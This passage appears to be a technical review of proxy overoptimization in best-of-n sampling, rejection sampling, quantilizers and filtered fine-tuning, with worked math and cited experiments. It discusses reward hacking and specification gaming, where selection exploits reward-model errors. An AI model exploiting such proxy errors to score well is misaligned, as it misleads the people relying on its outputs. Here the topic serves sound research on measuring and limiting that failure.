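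Gui and colleagues prove the general result for Gaussian error whose standard deviation σ(v) depends on quality. At extreme scores, the calibration curve approaches the quality level with the largest spread. This happens because the log-likelihood of a score s contains the term −s²/(2σ(v)²), whose magnitude grows with the square of the score, while the direct advantage of higher quality grows only in proportion to the score. At high enough scores, differences in spread therefore matter more than differences in quality. If the best outputs have the widest errors, strong selection favours them. If a quality level below the base average has the widest errors, strong enough selection will do worse than random choice.

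If quality has no lower limit, selecting on a proxy can do unlimited damage, even if the scores are right on average at every quality level. Suppose quality has the density ½·exp(−|v|) and the proxy scores every output of quality zero or above exactly. An output of negative quality −k is equally likely to score k² or −k² − 2k, which average to −k. A score of at least 9 then requires either a quality of 9 or more, which has a probability of 0.00006, or a quality of −3 or less and the higher of the two scores, which has a probability of 0.012. More than 99% of the outputs that pass therefore have negative quality, and raising the threshold selects worse ones.

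### Without independence

Predicting the calibration curve from the tail of the error distribution requires assuming that quality and error are independent, which commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* thought implausible. Testing a method against the curve doesn't require this assumption, because the grades that make up the curve already reflect any relation between quality and error.

One commenter argued that proxies typically work in the ordinary situations that led people to choose them and fail elsewhere. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people unless the world contains far more imitation faces than people, and an expert's opinion of a research proposal is informative unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The commenter did not expect such failures to behave like independent noise. Another suggested that one would expect independent, additive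 errors in a complex system under small disturbances, but that strong optimization is a large disturbance.

Kwa and Thomas expected similar results to hold under much weaker assumptions. For instance, they suggested that light-tailed error at every level of quality might be enough. A counterexample showed that this isn't enough, even if the proxy is also unbiased at every level.

In the counterexample, quality is standard normal, and the error is at first independent of quality and normal with a variance of 4. Expected quality at a score of 10 is then 2, and it rises without limit as the score rises. Removing the error from every output whose quality is outside the range from −1 to 1 makes the proxy more accurate, but expected quality at a score of 10 falls from 2 to about 0.56. This is because an output can now reach that score only by having a quality of 10, which is extremely rare, or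 by having a quality between −1 and 1 and a large error.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit as scores rise as 0. It is actually 1, because Gaussian error favours the top of the range, but they are still right that quality now has a ceiling where before it had none. The good result under independence depended on the proxy overrating excellent outputs as often and as badly as mediocre ones. I think this is the most damaging objection to using the theorems as practical guidance, since nobody would try to build a reward model with that property.

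Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case in which dependence between quality and error also reverses the usual advice about tails. Quality is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is lowest. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an output's quality must then be even closer to 0 for its error to be equally large. For example, if the minimum error is 1, expected quality among outputs scoring above 100 is about 0.0001 when the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 0.000001 when it is 1/x³.

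Some indirect evidence suggests that dependence between error and quality matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should prevent overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality, perhaps because outputs with large errors have features that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

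A theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, described in a later comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, gives a guarantee that does not require independence. It bounds the gap between proxy and true reward using their correlation under the base distribution and the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over base outputs, and it penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. In a simple version of the bound, which holds for any method, score-only or not, the average error can rise by at most its base standard deviation times the square root of the divergence.

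For a filter that keeps the best half of outputs, the divergence is 1, so the average error can rise by at most one standard deviation. For a filter that keeps the best hundredth, the divergence is 99 and the limit is about ten standard deviations. That limit is loose, since even selecting directly for Gaussian error would raise the average error by only 2.7 standard deviations. According to the comment, the guarantee is probably useful only when the base model is already capable, because it doesn't allow any outcome to become exponentially more likely than it was under the base model.

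## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n outputs, and its only setting is n. It reweights the base outputs using only their scores, so it satisfies the conditioning claim exactly. Best-of-n fails when some of the highest-scoring base outputs were already bad.

### The weight on each output

Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and let F(u) be the share of base outputs that score u or less. For output y to win as the first draw, the first draw must be y, which has probability p(y), and the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, which has probability F(U(y))^(n−1). The winner is equally likely to be any of the n draws, so

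q(y) = p(y) · n · F(U(y))^(n−1).

The factor after p(y) is the weight. At n = 100, the weight is 100 for the highest-scoring output, 37 at the 99th percentile, 0.6 at the 95th, and about 10⁻²⁸ at the median.

F(U(y)) is the output's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1, so best-of-n depends only on ranks, however extreme the top score is. The weight never exceeds n, so best-of-100 can make an output at most 100 times as likely as before.

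These are ranks within a single prompt. All the answers to an easy question may get higher raw scores than the answers to a hard one, but best-of-n never compares answers to different questions. A calibration curve for predicting best-of-n's results over many prompts should therefore show the quality at each within-prompt rank, averaged over the prompts.

### How much KL divergence it uses

Let r stand for the winner's rank. Under best-of-n, r has density n·r^(n−1), and the average of ln r is −1/n. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·r^(n−1)), which gives

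KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The exact divergence is almost one nat less than ln n. OpenAI notes that one might guess ln n because best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so strong selection requires many draws. Best-of-100 reaches 3.6 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws.

The derivation assumes that the same output is never drawn twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many outputs. In the paper's simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with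 n.

The formula is nearly exact when repeats are rare. If no output has a base probability above δ, it overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. The error is negligible for essays but can be large for one-word answers, where a chart of quality against KL divergence based on the formula will make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the base probability of the winning output and is close to the true value in their examples.

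### What the winner is worth

Let quality V and error X be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score U = V + X has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the calibration curve is the straight line E[V | U = u] = u/2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner of best-of-100 sampling has an average proxy score of 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Half of this, 1.77, is quality and the other half is error. With a perfect proxy, the winner's quality would average 2.51.

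| n | KL (nats) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's quality | Quality with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The imperfect proxy needs about 3,000 draws to match what a perfect one achieves with 100, but more draws always help.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the inflated score to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much. If X is evaluation noise, rescoring the winners of best-of-100 gives an average of 1.77, which exposes the inflation, but if X is repeatable error, the average is 3.55 again.

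### From the calibration curve to quality at each n

Write Q(r) for the average quality of base outputs at rank r. This is the calibration curve with ranks in place of scores. The average quality of best-of-n is the average of this curve under the winner's distribution of ranks:

quality at n = ∫₀¹ Q(r) · n·r^(n−1) dr.

Gui and colleagues call this the quantile identity. It holds whether or not quality and error are independent. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top of the curve. At n = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of base outputs.

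A defect in that top 1% can therefore ruin a proxy that looks good overall. Suppose the share of correct programs rises steadily from 30% at the lowest rank to 70% at the 99th percentile, but is only 20% in the top 1%. A random program is correct about 50% of the time. Best-of-8 raises this to a peak of 62%. The rate then falls to 50% for best-of-50, 38% for best-of-100, and close to 20% for best-of-1,000.

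The same identity gives the value of one more draw:

quality at n + 1 − quality at n = ∫₀¹ rⁿ(1 − r) dQ(r).

An extra draw changes the selection only if it beats the current winner. The factor rⁿ is the probability that all n earlier draws rank below r, and 1 − r is the probability that the new draw ranks above r. Their product is the probability that the new draw moves the winner past rank r, and dQ(r) is the change in quality there. The product is largest at r = n/(n + 1), so the expected change in quality from the 101st draw depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 99th percentile.

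Since the product is never negative, an extra draw can lower average quality only if the calibration curve falls somewhere, and for large n the fall must be near the top of the proxy's range. Gui and colleagues also prove that average quality has no more turning points as n increases than the calibration curve has, so best-of-n can smooth out a dip in the curve but cannot create one. The tail results in the previous section therefore also apply here when errors are independent. Gaussian error never causes a decline, while Student-t error eventually can.

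The n at which a proxy error shows up depends on which scores it affects. If two calibration curves differ only in the top 0.01% of outputs by proxy score, best-of-100 has a 1% chance of returning an output from that range, and best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance. A test with 100 draws per prompt therefore provides very little information about results with 10,000.

OpenAI's estimator needs only one pool of N graded outputs to measure best-of-n for every n up to N. For each n, it averages the result over every possible subset of n outputs. The output ranked k from the bottom wins in a share C(k−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. In a pool of four with n = 2, these shares are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 from worst to best.

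### A race between correct and incorrect answers

When every answer is either correct or incorrect, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one. Comparing these two maxima gives another way to see why the curve might turn down. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse best-of-n through this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

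Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. With few draws the means matter most, and with many draws the standard deviations do. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the incorrect maximum starts behind and eventually catches up. Setting μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) equal to μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n) gives the crossover:

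n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If correct answers score one point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000. The formula is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the estimated spreads. It also ignores that a prompt may produce many more incorrect answers than correct ones. Yano and colleagues present the crossover as the approximate point where the two maxima meet, which need not be the best n.

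Even when best-of-n selects correct answers more reliably as n grows, an imperfect proxy slows the improvement. With a perfect checker, selection fails only if all n draws are wrong, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with n. With Gaussian scores from an imperfect reward model, the probability of failure shrinks only about as fast as a negative power of n.

Best-of-n sampling has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the first extra draw helps and whether many draws help. Khalaf and colleagues name the same four regimes.

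| First extra draw | Many draws | Regime | Gaussian scores of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | help | monotonic improvement | higher mean, at least as much spread |
| helps | hurt | reward hacking | higher mean, less spread |
| hurts | help | reward grokking | lower mean, more spread |
| hurts | hurt | immediate decline | lower mean, no more spread |

For tasks with correct or incorrect answers, going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. The probability that it does is the reward model's rank accuracy, a standard measure of its quality. A reward model can have good rank accuracy and still tend to give the top score to an incorrect answer at large n.

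Khalaf and colleagues say that these four regimes cover every case in which true quality is bounded, because quality can have at most one peak or trough as n grows. That limit is guaranteed when the calibration curve turns at most once, but a curve with more turns can break it. For example, suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of ranks, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. Average quality is then 0.92 at n = 8, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and above 0.99 at n = 1,000,000. In practice, someone who sees quality fall or rise may wrongly assume that the trend will continue.

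### How often the curve turns down

Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. The dataset covers five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model. For each pairing, they measured the top-tail excess, which is the average correctness of the top eighth of answers minus the average correctness of all answers.

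The excess was negative in six of the 65 pairings, all of them on the Python task. In four of the six, the drop in correctness was clearly established:

- With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32.
- With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, a single random draw did best, and best-of-32 was worse by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points respectively.

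Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of these four models, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

They also asked whether the failures were predictable. They split the prompts for each pairing in half, chose a limit on n using one half, and checked on the other half whether the limit helped. It clearly did in nine of 130 tests, eight on the Python task and one on science questions. The top-tail excess identified these nine with an AUC of 0.983, where AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random failing case as riskier than a random healthy one. Ordinary rank accuracy achieved 0.972, and the difference was not statistically significant. In this dataset, rank accuracy was nearly as good a warning sign as the measure designed for the purpose, although in theory it can miss a bad tail.

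The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without grading the answers, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing. The top scores can be widely spread because a few answers are excellent or because a few are badly overrated, and the scores alone don't show which.

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues changed only the reward model's input. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the same answers with and without the questions. With the questions, correctness showed no clear downturn as n increased. Without them, it peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower by n = 256, and the highest-scoring 1% of answers went from better than average to worse than average. However, hiding the questions while keeping the usual chat format caused no clear downturn, so the change of format may have been responsible.

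Yano and colleagues, however, argue that decline is common in practice. They used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with six highly ranked reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had larger variance, which is the condition for eventual decline when scores are Gaussian. The two results are compatible, since Gui and colleagues averaged over whole tasks and stopped at 32 draws, and performance may decline on some problems while the average improves.

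### Softer selection

The simplest response to a bad tail is to use a smaller n. Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling that requires no grading. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once the estimated crossover has passed. With a reward model for which accuracy was especially prone to decline as n grew, the rule saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where plain best-of-n declined. The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, which may be false when the reward model is bad.

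Soft best-of-n also takes n draws, but it returns each one with probability proportional to exp(U/β) instead of always returning the highest scorer. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives a random draw. As n grows with β fixed, the distribution approaches the exponential tilt derived in the section on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Selection now depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, unless the developer converts scores to ranks first.

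Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, with a proxy that was accurate except among its top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. When these responses made up the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 draws or more.

They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which picks the number of draws at random: one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. The weight at rank r is

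(1 + μr) · exp(−μ(1 − r)).

With ranks as the scores, best-of-Poisson is almost the same as an exponential tilt. At equal average rank, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilt's. It is therefore an easy way to approximate the tilt with one continuous setting, but it offers little protection of its own against proxy error. With 100 draws on average, its weight at the 99th percentile is 36.8, compared with 37.0 for best-of-100.

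HedgeTune provides this protection by choosing the value of n, β or μ. It uses a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true grades to calculate how average quality changes with the setting, then finds the point where the rate of change is zero. For the Python example with the bad top 1%, it would choose n = 8. The grades can come from experts or from a stronger model that is too expensive to use every time. HedgeTune assumes a single turning point, so it could choose the wrong setting if the calibration curve has several.

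A simple limit on n may work as well as softer weights. On the six pairings with a negative top-tail excess, Gui and colleagues found that a limit on n and a rank-based form of soft best-of-n each raised correctness by 9.2 points over best-of-32.

### Pessimistic selection

A pessimistic rule treats a high score as less trustworthy when there is little evidence to support it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin with a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

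C/n + √(n·ε²),

where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on base outputs and C measures how rare ideal answers are. If there is one ideal answer and the base model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100.

The first term shrinks with n because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to n. This is a worst case and, like the chi-squared bound in the previous section, it is loose for Gaussian error. However, Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at about the rate of the second term, because rare outputs have large errors that only show up when n is large.

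In best-of-n, a single number controls both how many candidates there are and how hard the method selects. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. Its weight is

w = max(0, (U − λ)/β),

where β sets the strength of selection and λ is a cut-off chosen to make the average weight 1. An output two points above the cut-off gets only twice the weight of an output one point above it. The algorithm estimates λ from the n draws, then accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one accepted. Extra draws bring the result closer to this fixed distribution without selecting any harder, so the guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

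They compared the two methods at 8,192 draws with the language model Phi-3-Mini. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, pessimism improved accuracy by 0.9% over the base model, while best-of-n reduced it by 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, pessimism improved accuracy by 12.4% and best-of-n by 13.1%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each case but did not look for the best n. Pessimism seems most useful when the proxy is poor and there is no way to tell when to stop sampling.

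Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, combine exponential and linear weights. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their weight is

w ∝ [1 + (α − 1)U/β]^(1/(α−1)).

This weighting becomes exponential as α approaches 1 and is linear at α = 2. With β = 0.1, an output scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of an output scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times under the linear rule.

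The method sets α separately for each prompt, using an estimate of how the highest scores are distributed. It selects cautiously when many outputs score close to the maximum and aggressively when high scores are rare, on the grounds that a mild rule would seldom pick the few best answers. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" to describe many scores lying near a fixed maximum, although the term usually refers to extreme errors. In tests with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, the method reached higher true quality than the linear rule and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n.

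The estimate uses only the scores, so it doesn't show whether correct answers dominate a heavy upper tail. Yano and colleagues point out that such a tail is no problem if they do. Score spread also predicted poorly in Gui and colleagues' tests, which suggests caution, although they measured spread differently. The estimate is also unreliable with fewer than about 50 draws.

These weights never decrease as the score rises, so they can't give good outputs more weight than bad ones that score higher. In the Python example, the best choice would be to discard the top 1% of programs and pick from the next 1%, of which almost 70% are correct, but no weighting of this kind can match that accuracy.

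Another approach is to change the score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the proxy score and then run best-of-n on the result. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, and they use this error as the penalty. Two answers with the same proxy score can then have different chances of being selected, so the method no longer reweights answers by the original proxy score alone.

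On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Adding the penalty raised the peak to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at n = 512. On two harder sets of problems, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and the reward model together. On the hardest, BigBench-Hard, accuracy at n = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model, 11.0% with both and 22.1% with the penalty alone, so adding the reward model's scores to the penalty lowered accuracy there.

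Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format higher, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. Familiar answers may be better because they are more often right or because an automatic checker can read them. The penalized score is also a new proxy with its own calibration curve, so a developer who adopts it must grade outputs again at each score level before predicting how best-of-n will behave.

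## Rejection sampling and training on accepted outputs

Unlike best-of-n, rejection sampling lets the number of draws vary. The term can mean drawing until an output's score passes a threshold, accepting each output with a probability that depends on its score, or training a model on accepted outputs. The first two reweight the base distribution by score alone, while training only approximates such a reweighting.

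### Exact sampling procedures

Suppose a share s of base outputs score above the threshold. Sampling until one passes takes 1/s draws on average, and the accepted output follows exactly the base distribution conditioned on passing.

In statistics, rejection sampling usually means accepting each draw with some probability. If output y is accepted with probability exp((U(y) − U_max)/β), where U_max is the highest possible score, the chance of drawing and accepting y is proportional to p(y) · exp(U(y)/β). The accepted outputs therefore follow the exponential tilt exactly.

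In the earlier example of a proxy that gives scores of 1, 2 or 3, the procedure with β = 1 accepts 14% of the outputs that score 1, 37% of those that score 2 and all of those that score 3. The accepted outputs have an average quality of 62, up from 52, and each takes about 2.6 draws.

This procedure needs a correct value for U_max. If the value is too low, all outputs above it have the same acceptance probability, so the tilt toward higher U stops at that value.

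### What a pass is worth

Many checkers only pass or fail an output. Let π be the share of base outputs that are correct, T the share of correct outputs that pass (the true-positive rate) and F the share of wrong outputs that pass (the false-positive rate). Bayes' rule gives

P(correct | pass) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

A pass therefore multiplies the odds that an output is correct by T/F. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

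Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 18. A model writes a correct program 20% of the time on an easier task and 1% of the time on a harder one. It makes up to N attempts and returns the first program that passes, or nothing if none does. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a correct program as

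(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a = πT is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all.

| Attempts | Easier task: some program passes | Easier task: correct program returned | Harder task: some program passes | Harder task: correct program returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 18% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 71% | 58% | 26% | 4% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 45% | 7% |
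| 100 | almost 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 15% |

The share of passing programs that are correct is the same however many attempts the model makes: 82% on the easier task and 15% on the harder one. On the harder task, going from one attempt to 100 raises the chance of returning a correct program from 0.9% to 15%, but also the chance of returning a wrong one from 5% to 84%.

When tasks vary in difficulty, making more attempts per task can lower the share of passing programs that are correct. If half of the tasks are easier and half harder, 68% of the returned programs are correct with one attempt per task, but only 49% with 100 attempts. The easier tasks mostly get a passing program early, so later passes come mainly from the harder ones.

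A stricter threshold can raise the ceiling, because it changes T and F. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that rejection sampling and best-of-n have the same accuracy limit, which depends on the ratio T/F as the threshold approaches the top of the score range. If that ratio approaches 10 and 20% of base outputs are correct, accuracy levels off at 71%.

Before that limit, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, provided the calibration curve never falls. It saves draws by stopping as soon as an output is good enough. With a perfect checker and a 50% success rate, rejection sampling always returns a correct answer and uses two draws on average, while best-of-2 returns a correct answer 75% of the time.

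As with best-of-n, results with few draws are generally not enough to predict results with many. When Dorner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model as checkers on grade-school mathematics problems, the two were equally useful with a small budget, but a noticeable gap appeared as the budget grew.

### Experiments with imperfect checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on accuracy from resampling on short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, and much more extensive tests to measure true correctness. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

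One task was to find the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to integers and passed because the original tests contained only integers. Running those tests again would give the same result, so the error is repeatable.

They also calculated that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. They attribute this to easy tasks passing within a few attempts, which leaves tasks where false passes are more likely. The share of false passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

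Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding about weaker models, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs, so a larger share of its passing programs can be wrong even if each wrong program is less likely to pass. For example, if the two models succeed 10% and 90% of the time and every correct program passes, 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the stronger model's.

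Reward models with a fixed threshold showed a similar pattern. Sixteen of 19 passed more of the wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A checker's error rates are specific to the model whose answers it checks.

Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Iyengar used eight language models as judges and compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine randomly chosen calls. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote accepted more correct answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%). A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote cut false acceptances by a quarter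 and raised the rate of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points at 64 attempts.

Strictness can also hurt when there are few attempts. In a test on real software repairs, an agent with one attempt per problem succeeded 32.5% of the time without a checker and 25.1% with a checker, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. Stricter thresholds became worthwhile from about four attempts.

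### Quantilizers

A threshold can also be set by rank. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to choosing the action with the highest score.

A q-quantilizer never makes any output more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose each output has some hidden cost c(y), which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying each cost by its output's new probability and adding up gives

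average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base distribution) / q.

If ordinary actions do $10 of unmeasured damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most $100 on average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer is the best strategy that guarantees this kind of limit. It gives the highest-scoring outputs all the extra probability allowed by the cap on each output's probability, so no other strategy with the same cap has a higher average score. A strategy that exceeds the cap for some output would break the damage limit if that output caused all the unmeasured damage.

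Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can each make an output at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With normally distributed scores, the quantilizer's outputs average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10, but the quantilizer also moves further from the base distribution, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats compared with 1.4.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what the guarantee requires. If the proxy never underrates an output and overrates base outputs by k points on average, the average quality under a q-quantilizer is at least its average score minus k/q. For example, if k is 0.5 and the top tenth of outputs (q = 0.1) has an average score of 58, their average quality is at least 53. If the top hundredth (q = 0.01) has an average score of 62, their average quality is only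 guaranteed to be at least 12.

The guarantee fails if the proxy can underrate outputs without limit. Large underestimates can then cancel large overestimates in the base average, so the average error can be small even when the proxy greatly overrates the top scorers. Carey shows that in this case only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. If the proxy can overrate outputs only up to a limit but can still underrate them without limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization.

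Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed scores, drawn from simulated control and games, training them on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers had better true performance than reinforcement learning agents in all three. In Hopper, where the flawed score rewarded a robot for leaning forward, a 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task that met the guarantee's conditions. The demonstrations were limited and the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, so the theory was a poor predictor of which task would benefit.

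MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes ten successive decisions at 0.1 each, some sequences can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing a whole plan from the top tenth of plans limits this increase to a factor of 10, but the agent must then score whole plans.

The remaining choice is q, which sets the strength of selection. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting it from a measured bound on the proxy's error for ordinary behaviour. If the estimates at the very top of the range are too noisy, the best distribution under such a bound cuts off that part too, so it is not a quantilizer.

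### Training on accepted outputs

Filtering every answer at the time of use takes a lot of compute, so developers often train the model on outputs that passed the filter. STaR (2022) has a model write out its reasoning, then fine-tunes it on the attempts that reached the correct answer. RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning, uses the answers that a reward model scores highest. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes fine-tuning on high-reward answers as a core part of current post-training, and notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used it to stabilize reinforcement learning.

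If the model learned the accepted distribution perfectly, a second round with the same fixed test would change nothing, because every output would already pass. Conditioning on the same event twice gives the same distribution as conditioning on it once, so any gains from later rounds must come from something else.

Real training is imperfect and uses a limited number of samples. A model may solve a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, so a first round of 100 attempts will probably yield no solution to train on. If training on other problems raises the success rate to one in 50, a second round of 100 attempts will probably include a solution. This improvement comes from generalization, which the original model's calibration curve can't predict.

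When evaluation noise is fresh each round, later rounds can also keep raising the share of correct answers. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The first round triples the odds that an answer is correct, which raises the share of correct answers to 43%. If the checker makes new, independent errors each round, the odds triple again each time, and the share rises to 69% and then 87%. If the same answers pass every time, the share stays at 43%.

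A developer can also change which outputs are accepted by raising the threshold between rounds. Keeping the top tenth of each round's outputs raises the threshold automatically, as in truncation selection over generations.

*Is it RL or Data? (2026)* compared one round of training on correct answers with three rounds, each using new samples from the latest model. The extra rounds raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points but had almost no effect on problems of a different kind. The three-round version also took more training steps, and running the same model on a different machine could change its result by up to 2.3 points. The new samples may therefore explain only part of the small gain.

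False passes also enter the training data. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easier and harder tasks, one attempt per task means that 79% of accepted programs come from easier tasks and 32% of all accepted programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that such errors limit how far a weak model can improve through filtered training, though they did not test this. Keeping an equal number of accepted programs per task would restore the balance between tasks but increase the share of wrong programs, since only 15% of the passing programs on harder tasks are correct.

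### What imitating success optimizes

Russo calls it success conditioning when a model learns to act as it did in the attempts that succeeded. Suppose that in some situation a model chooses action a with probability p(a), and that this action leads to success with probability Q(a). The average success rate is then S, the average of Q(a) over the model's choices. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the action is

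p(a) · Q(a)/S.

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. If the model changes only this one choice, its success rate goes from S to the average of Q(a)²/S, where Q(a) is the success rate when the model takes action a and S is the average of Q(a) over the model's original choices. The new success rate equals S + Var(Q)/S, where Var(Q) is the variance of Q(a) over those same choices, so the relative improvement is Var(Q)/S².

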